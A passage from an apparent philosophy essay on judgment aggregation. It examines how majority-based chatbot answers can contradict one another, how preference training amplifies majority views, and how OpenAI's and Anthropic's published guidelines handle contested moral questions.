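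A harder objection is that consistency can cost accuracy. Suppose that exactly one of p, r and not-q is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. An advisor could give all three answers anyway, or it could make them consistent by replacing not-q with q:

| Answers given | Right if p is false | Right if r is false | Right if not-q is false | Average right | Chance that all are right |
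|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, r, not-q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| p, r, q | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1 in 3 |

The inconsistent answers serve people who use each answer separately. If 3,000 users each ask one question, 1,000 for each proposition, an average of 2,000 get a right answer under the inconsistent policy and about 1,667 under the consistent one. Users who ask about q lose the most from the consistent policy, which lowers their chance of a right answer from two in three to one in three.

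The consistent answers suit people who need every answer to be right. A school that bases its catering rules on all three answers, and must start again if any of them is wrong, has no chance of success if the answers are p, r and not-q, but a one-in-three chance if they are p, r and q.

Most users fall somewhere in between. Suppose a user gets one point for each right answer and a bonus if all three are right. Making the answers consistent loses the user a third of a point on average but adds a one-third chance of the bonus, so it helps the user if the bonus is worth more than one point.

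Consistency reduces average accuracy more as the set of claims grows. If exactly one of n claims is false, an advisor that asserts them all gets n − 1 right. If it reverses one at random, it gets all n right with probability 1/n and only n − 2 right otherwise. Reversing a claim therefore loses 1 − 2/n right answers on average, so the bonus for getting every claim right must be worth more than n − 2 right answers to make up for it. For ten claims, the bonus must be worth more than eight right answers.

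This is why the preface paradox is so persuasive. An author who has made 200 well-supported claims, and knows that one of them is probably wrong, would almost certainly make her book worse by picking a claim and asserting the opposite. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have developed an account of rational belief that allows for such cases. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson describes consistency as the traditional requirement on beliefs and explains how to evaluate beliefs by their accuracy. On this approach, a set of beliefs is defective if some alternative would be at least as accurate in every possible case and more accurate in at least one. In the example above, the set p, r and not-q passes this test because each of the seven other combinations of answers is less accurate in at least one of the three cases. Littlejohn (2024) likewise argues that, on at least one important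 notion of belief, a person can rationally hold beliefs that she knows entail a contradiction.

Others think that accuracy isn't enough. In *Collective Wisdom*, List imagines experts advising a city on air pollution, whose three majority judgments about its level and its effects on health contradict one another. List treats coherence and correspondence with the facts as separate tests of wisdom, and says that accuracy doesn't make up for certain failures of coherence. The table suggests why, at least for some users. A resident deciding whether to move away needs a view of the whole situation, and she can't get one from three judgments if only two are right and she doesn't know which.

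The accuracy calculation shows that an advisor need not always make its answers consistent. This is compatible with the argument from advice, which requires only a warning. The author gives such a warning in her preface, where she tells readers to expect some errors but keeps her best judgment on each point. A chatbot could do the same for p, r and not-q, and its warning would be more useful than hers because it could place the error in one of three answers rather than somewhere in a book. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is closer to the author's preface, and the shopper couldn't learn from it that these particular answers conflict.

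### Papers with many authors

The philosophers Liam Kofi Bright, Haixin Dang and Remco Heesen defend issue-by-issue majority voting as the standard for what a coauthored scientific paper should assert. Their proposal includes an important restriction, so it does not straightforwardly support the majority chatbot.

They ask which conditions from the theory of judgment aggregation reflect norms that scientists already accept. They accept consistency, deductive closure, anonymity and systematicity, and also that a paper should include any relevant claim that all its authors accept and should treat a claim and its negation alike. They reject three other conditions:

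- Completeness: a paper on a topic need not assert or deny every related proposition.
- Expert rights: a specialist should persuade her co-authors, not have the final say on her own part of the work.
- Universal domain: authors who disagree too much need not produce a paper at all. In 2008, for instance, nearly a third of about 600 physicists on a Fermilab experiment refused to sign a preprint about signs of possible new particles.

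List and Pettit's impossibility theorem no longer applies if a group gives up either completeness or universal domain. Bright, Dang and Heesen consider dropping completeness by having a research team assert only what a large enough majority accepts. This can keep the team's claims consistent, but only unanimity also guarantees that the team asserts everything that follows from them, and unanimity is unrealistic for a team of hundreds. Bright, Dang and Heesen therefore drop universal domain. They propose that the team follow the majority on each claim if the resulting set of claims is consistent and deductively closed, and publish nothing otherwise.

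So the co-authors in the farming example could not publish p, r and not-q. Leaving out q would not solve the problem either, because Bright, Dang and Heesen think critics may hold a paper to what its claims imply.

They also apply the norm of consistency only to what a group publishes, not to what it believes. This matters for chatbots because a text can then be subject to the norm even if no person or group believes everything in it. They regard the norm as evident and don't derive it from readers' interests, but the argument from advice would explain it, since other scientists build on published claims.

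The proposal fits chatbots less well than research teams for two reasons. First, a research team can usually wait until its members agree, but the shopper at the meat counter needs an answer now. Second, Bright, Dang and Heesen apply the norm to each publication separately, so different papers may contradict one another. If each conversation counts as a paper, a chatbot that contradicts itself only across conversations doesn't violate the norm. But readers of science can see from the names on two papers that different people wrote them, while the shopper can't tell that Monday's and Wednesday's answers came from different majorities.

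### When experts' numbers don't add up

Estimates can conflict in the same way as yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
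| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |

Each expert's output per worker times number of workers equals that expert's GDP forecast, but multiplying the medians gives €2,756 billion, which is €144 billion less than median GDP. Multiplying the averages instead gives €3,090 billion, but the average of the three GDP forecasts is about €3,016 billion. Dietrich and List prove a new impossibility theorem that extends the problem from yes-or-no judgments to quantities like these.

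A journalist who wants one number for GDP can use €2,900 billion, but a finance ministry could end up with inconsistent budget figures if its officials start from different medians. Suppose taxes take 40% of GDP. An official who starts from median GDP will expect revenue of €1,160 billion, while a colleague who starts from the medians for workers and their output will expect about €1,102 billion. If one of them plans spending and the other plans borrowing, the budget will have a gap of €58 billion that none of the experts predicted.

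There are still good reasons to use medians. One wild estimate hardly affects them, and no expert can pull a median towards her own estimate by exaggerating. Dietrich and List also show that the probability that every median is exactly right approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided the experts judge independently and each is more than 50% likely not to overestimate a variable and more than 50% likely not to underestimate it. The contradictions then disappear because the true values are consistent with one another.

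Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since experts often share evidence that may mislead all of them. Under weaker assumptions, larger panels are still more accurate but need not approach certainty. Consistency may therefore come with accuracy as panels grow, but this is little help to a ministry with three experts and a budget due this year.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has published real figures of this kind. Its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2020) gives medians of officials' projections for variables such as inflation, made "under their individual assessments of projected appropriate monetary policy". Each official forecasts the economy on the assumption that the bank will do what that official thinks best. A 2008 edition gives a "central tendency" that leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections for each variable separately, so different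 officials may be excluded for different variables.

An invented example with three officials shows what can go wrong:

| | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official A | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Official B | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Official C | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Median | 2.4% | 3.5% |

Only Official B expects inflation of 2.4%, and B would set the interest rate at 4.0%. Official C would set it at 3.5%, but expects higher inflation as a result. The medians combine B's inflation with C's interest rate, which nobody on the committee expects or recommends. They don't form a single forecast, although they don't strictly contradict each other, because no agreed formula connects inflation and interest rates as multiplication connects the three figures for GDP.

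Commentators have made this point about the real summary. Angry Bear's *Fed’s Summary of Economic Projections isn’t living up to its promises*, a blog post on the December 2024 edition, calls it 19 individual forecasts bundled together and says the medians probably don't all come from one official. It adds that market participants want a forecast from the Fed as a whole and treat the medians as a crude substitute. Brookings' *Federal Reserve economic projections* argues that the summary can be useful, but only to readers who understand how the Fed constructs it and what it doesn't represent.

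The summary is an attributed report, and its notes contain the kind of warning that the argument from advice requires, but readers who want a single forecast can skip the notes. The summary's future is also uncertain. In June 2026 the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit an interest-rate projection, which left 18 instead of the usual 19, and began a review of the bank's communications (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). By September the Fed was considering whether to stop making the forecasts, according to *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (Hoffman, 2026). Hoffman objects that the forecasts have been wrong, which would be a problem even if they were consistent with one another.

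### How users respond to moral advice

The argument from advice matters most if people accept a chatbot's answers without comparing them. Recent experiments suggest that people often do this, but none reproduces the shopper's situation, in which linked answers arrive on different days.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on timing. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive conversations made their judgments stricter or more lenient, depending on the instructions, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The control conversations had no effect. The sample is small, and a chatbot instructed to persuade is different from one that answers a question. Still, the result suggests that Monday's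 answer could keep influencing the shopper long after Wednesday's arrives.

Other studies from 2026 also found substantial effects. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. After reading a model's counterarguments, 32% reversed their judgment in one version and 37% in the other. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than artificial ones, but tended to move their judgments towards the artificial advisors' recommendations.

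Landes and colleagues tested whether an advisor's bad record makes people more careful. They had 490 people in the UK judge an everyday dilemma, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle after finding a better price online. The participants then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers and the others useless ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Everyone then received competent advice on the original dilemma and judged the dilemma again.

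Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that may be people answering differently the second time, which can't be separated out because everyone received advice, but the direction of the advice clearly made a difference. The chatbot's earlier performance did not detectably affect how persuasive it was, although people who had seen the absurd answers rated it much lower. In a further experiment, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model one response at a time, as long as the response seems good enough.

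If that is right, users consider each question alone when they accept an answer, much as an issue-by-issue majority does when it produces one. Even a shopper who catches the chatbot in a contradiction may be no more cautious about its next answer.

Contradictions that are easy to see do have some effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 Americans factual questions together with answers from a fictional AI system. Some of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, one stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Among people who saw a wrong answer with an explanation:

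| Explanation | Agreed with the wrong answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Contradicted the answer | 69.7% | 30.3% |

About 70% of people went along with an answer that the same paragraph contradicted. These contradictions were unintentional and occurred in the wrong answers to only three of the twelve questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The researchers expect contradictions to have little or no effect when they are hard to detect, and a conflict between three separate conversations is harder to detect than one within a paragraph.

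The same result is a reason to be cautious about consistency, because people relied most on wrong answers when the explanation was consistent. If a developer made a chatbot's answers agree without making them more accurate, users would lose one of the few signs that something is wrong.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ran the first experiment on inconsistent moral advice in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked ChatGPT in several ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking for a judgment on the trolley problem. People tended to follow whichever answer they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and 80% said they would have made the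 same judgment without it. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice, so the results describe people who were paying attention. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though not on every kind of decision.

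Each participant in Krügel and colleagues' study received one piece of advice, so no one received contradictory advice. The harm was that chance decided which moral view they came away with. A chatbot that always gave the majority answer would avoid that problem, because everyone who asked about q would hear the same thing, but it would still leave some of them with views that can't all be true.

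### Advice that nobody checks

Suppose the canteen's ordering system now recommends a supplier each week instead of placing the order itself, and the manager clicks "approve". If she approves everything without reading it, the canteen will still switch back and forth between the two farms and still lose £600 in ten weeks.

List calls anything that forms judgments a "proto-agent", whether or not it is also an agent. An expert panel that only writes reports is at most a proto-agent. The ordering system may also be only a proto-agent by itself, but the system and the manager together have judgments, aims and a way to act on them. This partnership acts on the system's judgments as a person acts on beliefs, so the practical argument for consistency applies to those judgments as it did when the system placed the orders.

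If the manager approves every recommendation, she may be following the advice automatically, or she may be checking it carefully and have an excellent advisor. She is following it automatically if she would approve bad recommendations too. Her employer could test this by slipping in an order for ten times the usual amount of chicken, or one that reverses last week's change of supplier without explanation.

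She may also check some parts of the advice and not others. Suppose a manager checks the quantities and prices closely but never asks why the system recommends one farm over another. She is using her own judgment about the budget but relying on the system's judgment about animals, so she is following it automatically with respect to q.

This affects what an advisor has to do about a contradiction. A warning is enough for a shopper who will read it and think about which answer to doubt. But if the manager approves each recommendation two seconds after it appears, a warning achieves nothing, and the system has to resolve the conflict itself or withhold its recommendation until she resolves it.

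## How language models come to answer in one voice

A chatbot learns to write from the text of millions of people, who disagree about questions such as whether factory farming is wrong. Its developer uses two training steps to make it answer in one voice. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the words of existing text. In preference training, people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer.

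### Learning from authors who disagree

If two thirds of the relevant texts assert p (causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong), a model that predicts text well should assign a probability of about two thirds to the next such text asserting p. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, reasoned that a model would pick up opinions this way, sentence by sentence, in proportion to how many authors hold them, and would then inherit any contradictions among the majority opinions. They tested this in what seems to be the first experiment of its kind.

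They made up a language in which an author can say only that one item ranks above or below another. In their illustration, the items are 200 tennis players. Each simulated author ranks some of the players by height, so her beliefs are consistent, and her texts state only what she believes. She often argues for a claim, for example that player 2 is taller than player 9 because player 2 is taller than player 1, who is taller than player 9. The majority views of such authors can form a cycle, as in Arrow's example of three voters.

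Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. They varied how much of the ranking the authors shared, and whether an author could write about any pair of players or only about pairs close together in her ranking. Each society's authors contributed equally to a collection of 101,000 texts, and Betz and Richardson trained a separate small model on each collection. To measure a model's degree of belief, they hid the word "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model assigned to "taller".

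These probabilities stayed close to the share of authors who held each belief when most authors had a view they could express. They could be far off for sentences that few authors wrote about. Most models were also more confident than these shares warranted, except those trained on many authors who strongly disagreed.

Betz and Richardson then looked at sets of three claims that cannot all be true, such as "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "1 is shorter than 3". They counted a violation of transitivity if the model's two lowest degrees of belief added up to more than 100%. (Support in the farming example would fail this test by 33 points, because its two lowest figures are 66% and 67%.) Some models violated transitivity in as many as one in five sets. Models tended to have more violations when the vote shares in their own society had more, with a correlation of 0.54.

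A correlation of 0.54 means that the societies' violations account for only about 29% of the variation between models. Betz and Richardson attribute the models' incoherence to aggregation "for lack of an alternative explanation", but a model trained on texts from a society with more disagreement might also contradict itself more because it learned less. The authors in these societies had nearly unrelated rankings, and Betz and Richardson note that diverse texts make facts harder to memorise. The close match between beliefs and vote shares on well-covered sentences still makes aggregation the more likely cause of at least part of the incoherence.

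The vote shares can also be coherent if we read them as probabilities. In the farming example, support for p, r (factory farming causes animals such pain for a minor benefit) and not-q (factory farming isn't wrong) adds up to exactly 200%, the most that the laws of probability allow. An average of consistent people's complete views always obeys those laws, so a model that adopted the shares exactly could hold coherent degrees of belief and contradict itself only when asked for a yes or a no.

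### From simulated authors to the internet

DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary by Betz's research group, says the experiments confirmed that large language models form their initial judgments by aggregating views in their training texts, and calls these judgments "hearsay". But Betz and Richardson's paper leaves open whether the inconsistencies of models trained on natural language, such as GPT-3, arise in this way. Their experiments used an invented language with no quantifiers, no complex sentences and no words like "must", and the simulated authors had no true ranking to discover. Betz and Richardson say that settling the question would take systematic tests of natural-language models of different sizes and designs, along with their training data.

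Nobody seems to have done this. The nearest evidence concerns facts. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more of their training documents contained the relevant facts. So a fact's frequency in natural text matters, but the study didn't examine opinions or count the authors behind them.

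Counting authors is important because some people write much more than others. In the experiment every author had one vote, whereas on the internet it is closer to one vote per text. Suppose that the people in the farming survey all write about farming, but not equally often:

| Who writes more | Texts for p | Texts for r | Texts for q | What most texts say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 67% | 34% | p, r and not-q |
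| Those who accept all three write twice as much | 75% | 75% | 51% | p, r and q |
| Those who accept only p write three times as much | 80% | 40% | 20% | p, not-r and not-q |

In the last two rows, a model that followed the majority of texts would be consistent even though the public isn't. The opposite can also happen, so we can't tell from a survey of the public whether a model trained on the public's writing will contradict itself.

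### One score for each answer

A pretrained model doesn't speak in one voice. If asked about p several times, it may answer once as a farmer and once as a vegan. Preference training makes it sound like the same assistant each time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an influential version. About 40 contractors ranked a model's alternative answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each answer a single numerical score. OpenAI then trained the original model to write answers with high scores.

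Majority preferences can go round in a circle, unlike the order of numbers. Suppose three raters compare three answers to "What should I buy for dinner?": (A) the cheap chicken, (B) the free-range chicken, and (C) beans.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score must contradict at least one of these majorities, because A cannot score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A all at once.

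How it does so depends on the data. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that the share of raters who prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal. If it collects three times as many comparisons of A with B, the scores come out in the order A, C, B:

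| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction, equal numbers of comparisons | Prediction, A and B compared three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| B with C | 67% | 50% | 45% |
| C with A | 67% | 50% | 45% |

The raters' opinions are the same in both cases. The developer has created a ranking by asking about one pair more often. The ranking puts A above C and C above B, and two of the three raters disagree with each of those placements.

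*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proved that standard preference training implicitly combines conflicting preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on each ballot. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu et al., 2025) proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. It also showed that, under a probabilistic model of raters' rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Real raters may disagree less randomly than this model assumes, since almost everyone prefers a relevant answer to gibberish.

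### How training can strengthen a contradiction

A reward model compares answers to the same request, so it ranks the answers about p and the answers about q separately, without checking whether the best answers are consistent with each other. If the respondents in the farming survey acted as raters and favoured whichever answer they agreed with, "yes" would score higher on p and r, and "no" would score higher on q.

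Training then exaggerates these majorities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) sets out the standard result for training that rewards high scores but penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. The trained model's odds of giving one answer rather than another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out evenly split, its trained odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. A majority of about two to one stays the same if β is 1, but becomes about a thousand to one if β is 0.1, the default in the paper's experiments.

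| β | Chance of "yes" on p | Chance of answering p, r and not-q in three separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A model can become more consistent in how it answers each question and, as a result, contradict itself across questions almost every time. Xiao and colleagues (2024) call the loss of minority answers "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

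The calculation assumes that raters reward agreement with their own opinions. But developers usually ask raters to judge whether an answer is helpful, accurate and safe, and a rater who rejects q may still prefer a reply that explains both sides. If most raters do, then by the same calculation the trained model will almost always explain both sides.

### Evidence that opinions narrow

Recent studies agree that today's assistants express a narrower range of views than people do, though few isolate preference training as the cause. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models.

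Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it gives a better test. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results, from the third section, fit the narrowing account. The largest assistant was much worse than its base model at playing respondents but slightly better at stating what share of them gave each answer. Training had reduced its ability to speak as many people while still leaving it able to report their disagreement.

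Raters' tastes, as well as their opinions, may make a model's answers more alike. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) found that raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text, which pushes a model towards the most typical reply even when several are equally good. That could make a model sound uniform without moving it towards any majority view.

The evidence on consistency is more mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices were less often circular, and the largest models' choices were circular in fewer than 1% of cases. Because the models differed in ability, however, better reasoning might explain the trend as well as preference training does. An earlier study points the other way. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore and colleagues put 8,000 questions on more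 than 300 topics to several models. Base models were more consistent than fine-tuned models, which were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights.

Neither study tested the kind of consistency at issue in the farming example. Moore and colleagues checked whether a model kept its position when they reworded or translated a question, or asked a related one. A model that always accepts p, always accepts r and always rejects q would do well on rewordings, and its preferences between outcomes might also be free of cycles.

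### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put online a system called Delphi, which gave moral judgments on actions that visitors typed in. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong. Jiang and colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments from existing collections, made largely by American crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay).

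Delphi's makers called the project descriptive. They had trained Delphi to predict how people judge everyday situations, rather than programming a moral theory into it. They traced the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics could start from the considered judgments of competent people. But Delphi's replies were verdicts, such as "It's wrong," that didn't mention the crowd workers whose opinion they were meant to reflect. A visitor who disagreed couldn't tell whether Delphi had reported that opinion correctly.

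A central objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat et al., 2022) is that a system that passes moral judgment on whatever anyone types in is doing normative work, whatever its makers intend. Talat and colleagues also argued that combining crowd workers' answers doesn't give those answers moral authority, and asked who would be accountable for the results. The objection seems right about the form of the replies. It is weaker against the prediction task itself, which a researcher could use to study public morality without telling anybody what to do.

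Betz and Richardson illustrated the inconsistency they wanted to explain with three answers from Delphi: it is wrong to hurt the cat so that the dog can survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat can survive, and wrong to let both die. Any two of these answers leave the owner one permissible option, but all three leave none. Strictly, they contradict each other only if some option must always be permissible, which philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas deny. A single crowd worker might also have given all three answers, leaving the owner just as stuck, so the example doesn't show that aggregation caused the inconsistency.

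After the early criticism, Delphi's makers introduced each reply on the website with "Delphi speculates" and added a notice that the system extrapolated its replies from a survey of US crowd workers. "Speculates" made the verdicts more tentative, but only the notice indicated whose opinions they were based on. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgments of US participants and reports that it has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

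### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers now publish documents that say, among other things, when a model should give its own verdict. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for different treatment of different questions:

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | Default answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | The position with the strongest evidence |
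| Contested moral question | Should euthanasia be legal? | Laws, norms and cultural perspectives, without a stance |
| Fundamental human rights violation | Should slavery be legal? | A clear statement that it is wrong |
| No moral ambiguity | Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | A plain yes or no |

On contested topics, the model was to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it was accepted and how well the evidence supported it. If asked "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the model could say it had no opinions and offer to present varying perspectives, or say it believed the topic was complex and set out both sides.

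These rules apply to each question separately, as issue-by-issue majority voting does. A model might reasonably decide that p has no serious opposition and answer yes. It might treat r as mainly a factual question about animals' pain and accept it on the evidence. It would probably treat q as a contested moral question and decline to take a stance. But p and r imply q, so the model would have committed itself to one side of a debate on which it claims to be neutral. In the terms of List and Pettit's theorem, its answers would be consistent but not deductively closed. It could avoid the problem by presenting several views on p or r as well.

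In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insisted that the model pick a side in a debate. An acceptable reply was to flip an imaginary coin and announce that it had landed on "yes". If the model flipped a coin separately for p, r and q, its answers would conflict one time in eight, whereas those of a chatbot that follows the majority would conflict every time. Nobody is likely to mistake a coin flip for a considered judgment, which may be the point of the joke.

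OpenAI also asked the model to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations", and gave the example of two students who hand in identical proofs and should get identical marks. This is what Kornhauser and Sager mean by consistency in a court. A chatbot that follows the majority could satisfy it by giving every user the same three conflicting answers.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a user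 or developer has to ask for a particular perspective explicitly. The model shouldn't infer the request from what it thinks they want to hear. This rules out the chatbot from the fifth section that settles its contradictions differently for a vegetarian and for a lover of cheap chicken.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news site's comparison of the revision with the August version, reports that OpenAI deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences. So GPT may sound different to different people, but it shouldn't guess which verdict each of them would like.

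According to 日本時事新聞, under other new rules GPT should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations and keep what a user said separate from what it inferred about her. A model that can do this could also check Wednesday's answer on q against Monday's answer on p, but the rules, as reported, are about remembering the user's statements, not the model's.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For instance, GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. By the same reasoning, GPT could tell the shopper that buying the £4 chicken seems to conflict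 with her principles and still leave her to decide whether to revise them.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and thinks the latest revision has widened the gap. On contested political and social questions, the current constitution, published in January 2026, sets much the same default for Claude as OpenAI does for its models: balanced information, neutral terms and no unprompted opinions. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude is still meant to state well-established facts plainly, even if some people dislike them.

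The constitution allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one, whereas the model in OpenAI's 2025 example says it has no opinions. A speaker with no opinion on q has nothing to reconcile with p and r. An opinion that Claude withholds can still conflict with what it has said, although the user can't check whether it does.

Anthropic also separates sincere assertions from other uses of language. Claude may write a persuasive essay or explain what a religious teaching means to believers without vouching for either. Such an explanation is one of Raz's detached statements. Like Raz's dinner guest, Claude can not only report believers' opinions but also work out what their principles imply.

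Anthropic asks Claude to spread its confidence across competing ethical views and to adjust general principles and particular intuitions in light of each other. This comes closer than a rule about balance to asking for consistency between p, r and q, because someone who follows it can't leave a principle and a verdict in conflict indefinitely. But it describes a way of thinking, and a user who asks Claude a single question about chicken may see no sign of it.

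Publishing such a document doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. In its main test, a model from the same developer judged each model's responses. These judges found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's document 79% of the time. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions and worse at avoiding political manipulation. A judge from the same developer may share the blind spots of the model it judges, and all the audited models are now old.

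### How users hear a first-person answer

Small changes in wording can affect how much people trust a chatbot. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the model said "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a spoken voice had a broader effect, raising accuracy ratings and making the speaker seem more humanlike.

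The first person can also make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When it expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, perhaps because people hear "I'm not sure" as information about this speaker's reliability and "it's not clear" as information about the subject.

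Neither experiment asked people whose opinion they thought they were reading. Someone can trust an answer more because it uses "I" and still assume it summarises what most people think, or what the company wants the model to say. A direct test would show one group the sentence "Factory farming isn't wrong" and another "Most people don't think factory farming is wrong", and ask each who holds that view. It would then tell both groups that the same chatbot accepts p and r, or reports that most people do, and ask whether the chatbot has contradicted itself.

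## Ways for an advisor to handle a contradictory majority

Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot accepts that causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong, and that factory farming does this, but denies that factory farming is wrong. The developer can make the chatbot give up one of these answers, or have it tell users that the public's views conflict. These options lead to different replies when a shopper asks, "Is factory farming wrong, and why?", because explaining why requires the chatbot to address the other two claims.

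### Methods that restore consistency

The premise-based procedure follows the majority on p and r and derives q. The advisor would tell the shopper, "Yes. It's wrong to cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit, and factory farming does that." She gets a verdict and a reason, but 66% of respondents reject the verdict.

The conclusion-based procedure follows the majority on q and ignores p and r. The chatbot would tell the shopper, "No, factory farming isn't wrong," but would have no reason to offer. In *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation*, Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre propose a way to fill in the missing premises. In the farming example, this means rejecting p or r, and the survey provides no basis for choosing, since each has 67% support. The chatbot could equally well answer, "No. Causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong, but factory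 farming doesn't do that," or "No. Factory farming does cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit, but there's nothing wrong with that."

A chatbot could also assert only what more than two thirds of people accept. Since p and r just pass this test and not-q just fails it, the chatbot would tell the shopper: "It's wrong to cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit, and factory farming does that. I have no view on whether factory farming is wrong." This answer doesn't contradict itself, but it leaves out the conclusion she asked about. List notes that groups with such rules risk stalemate, because a small minority can block any judgment.

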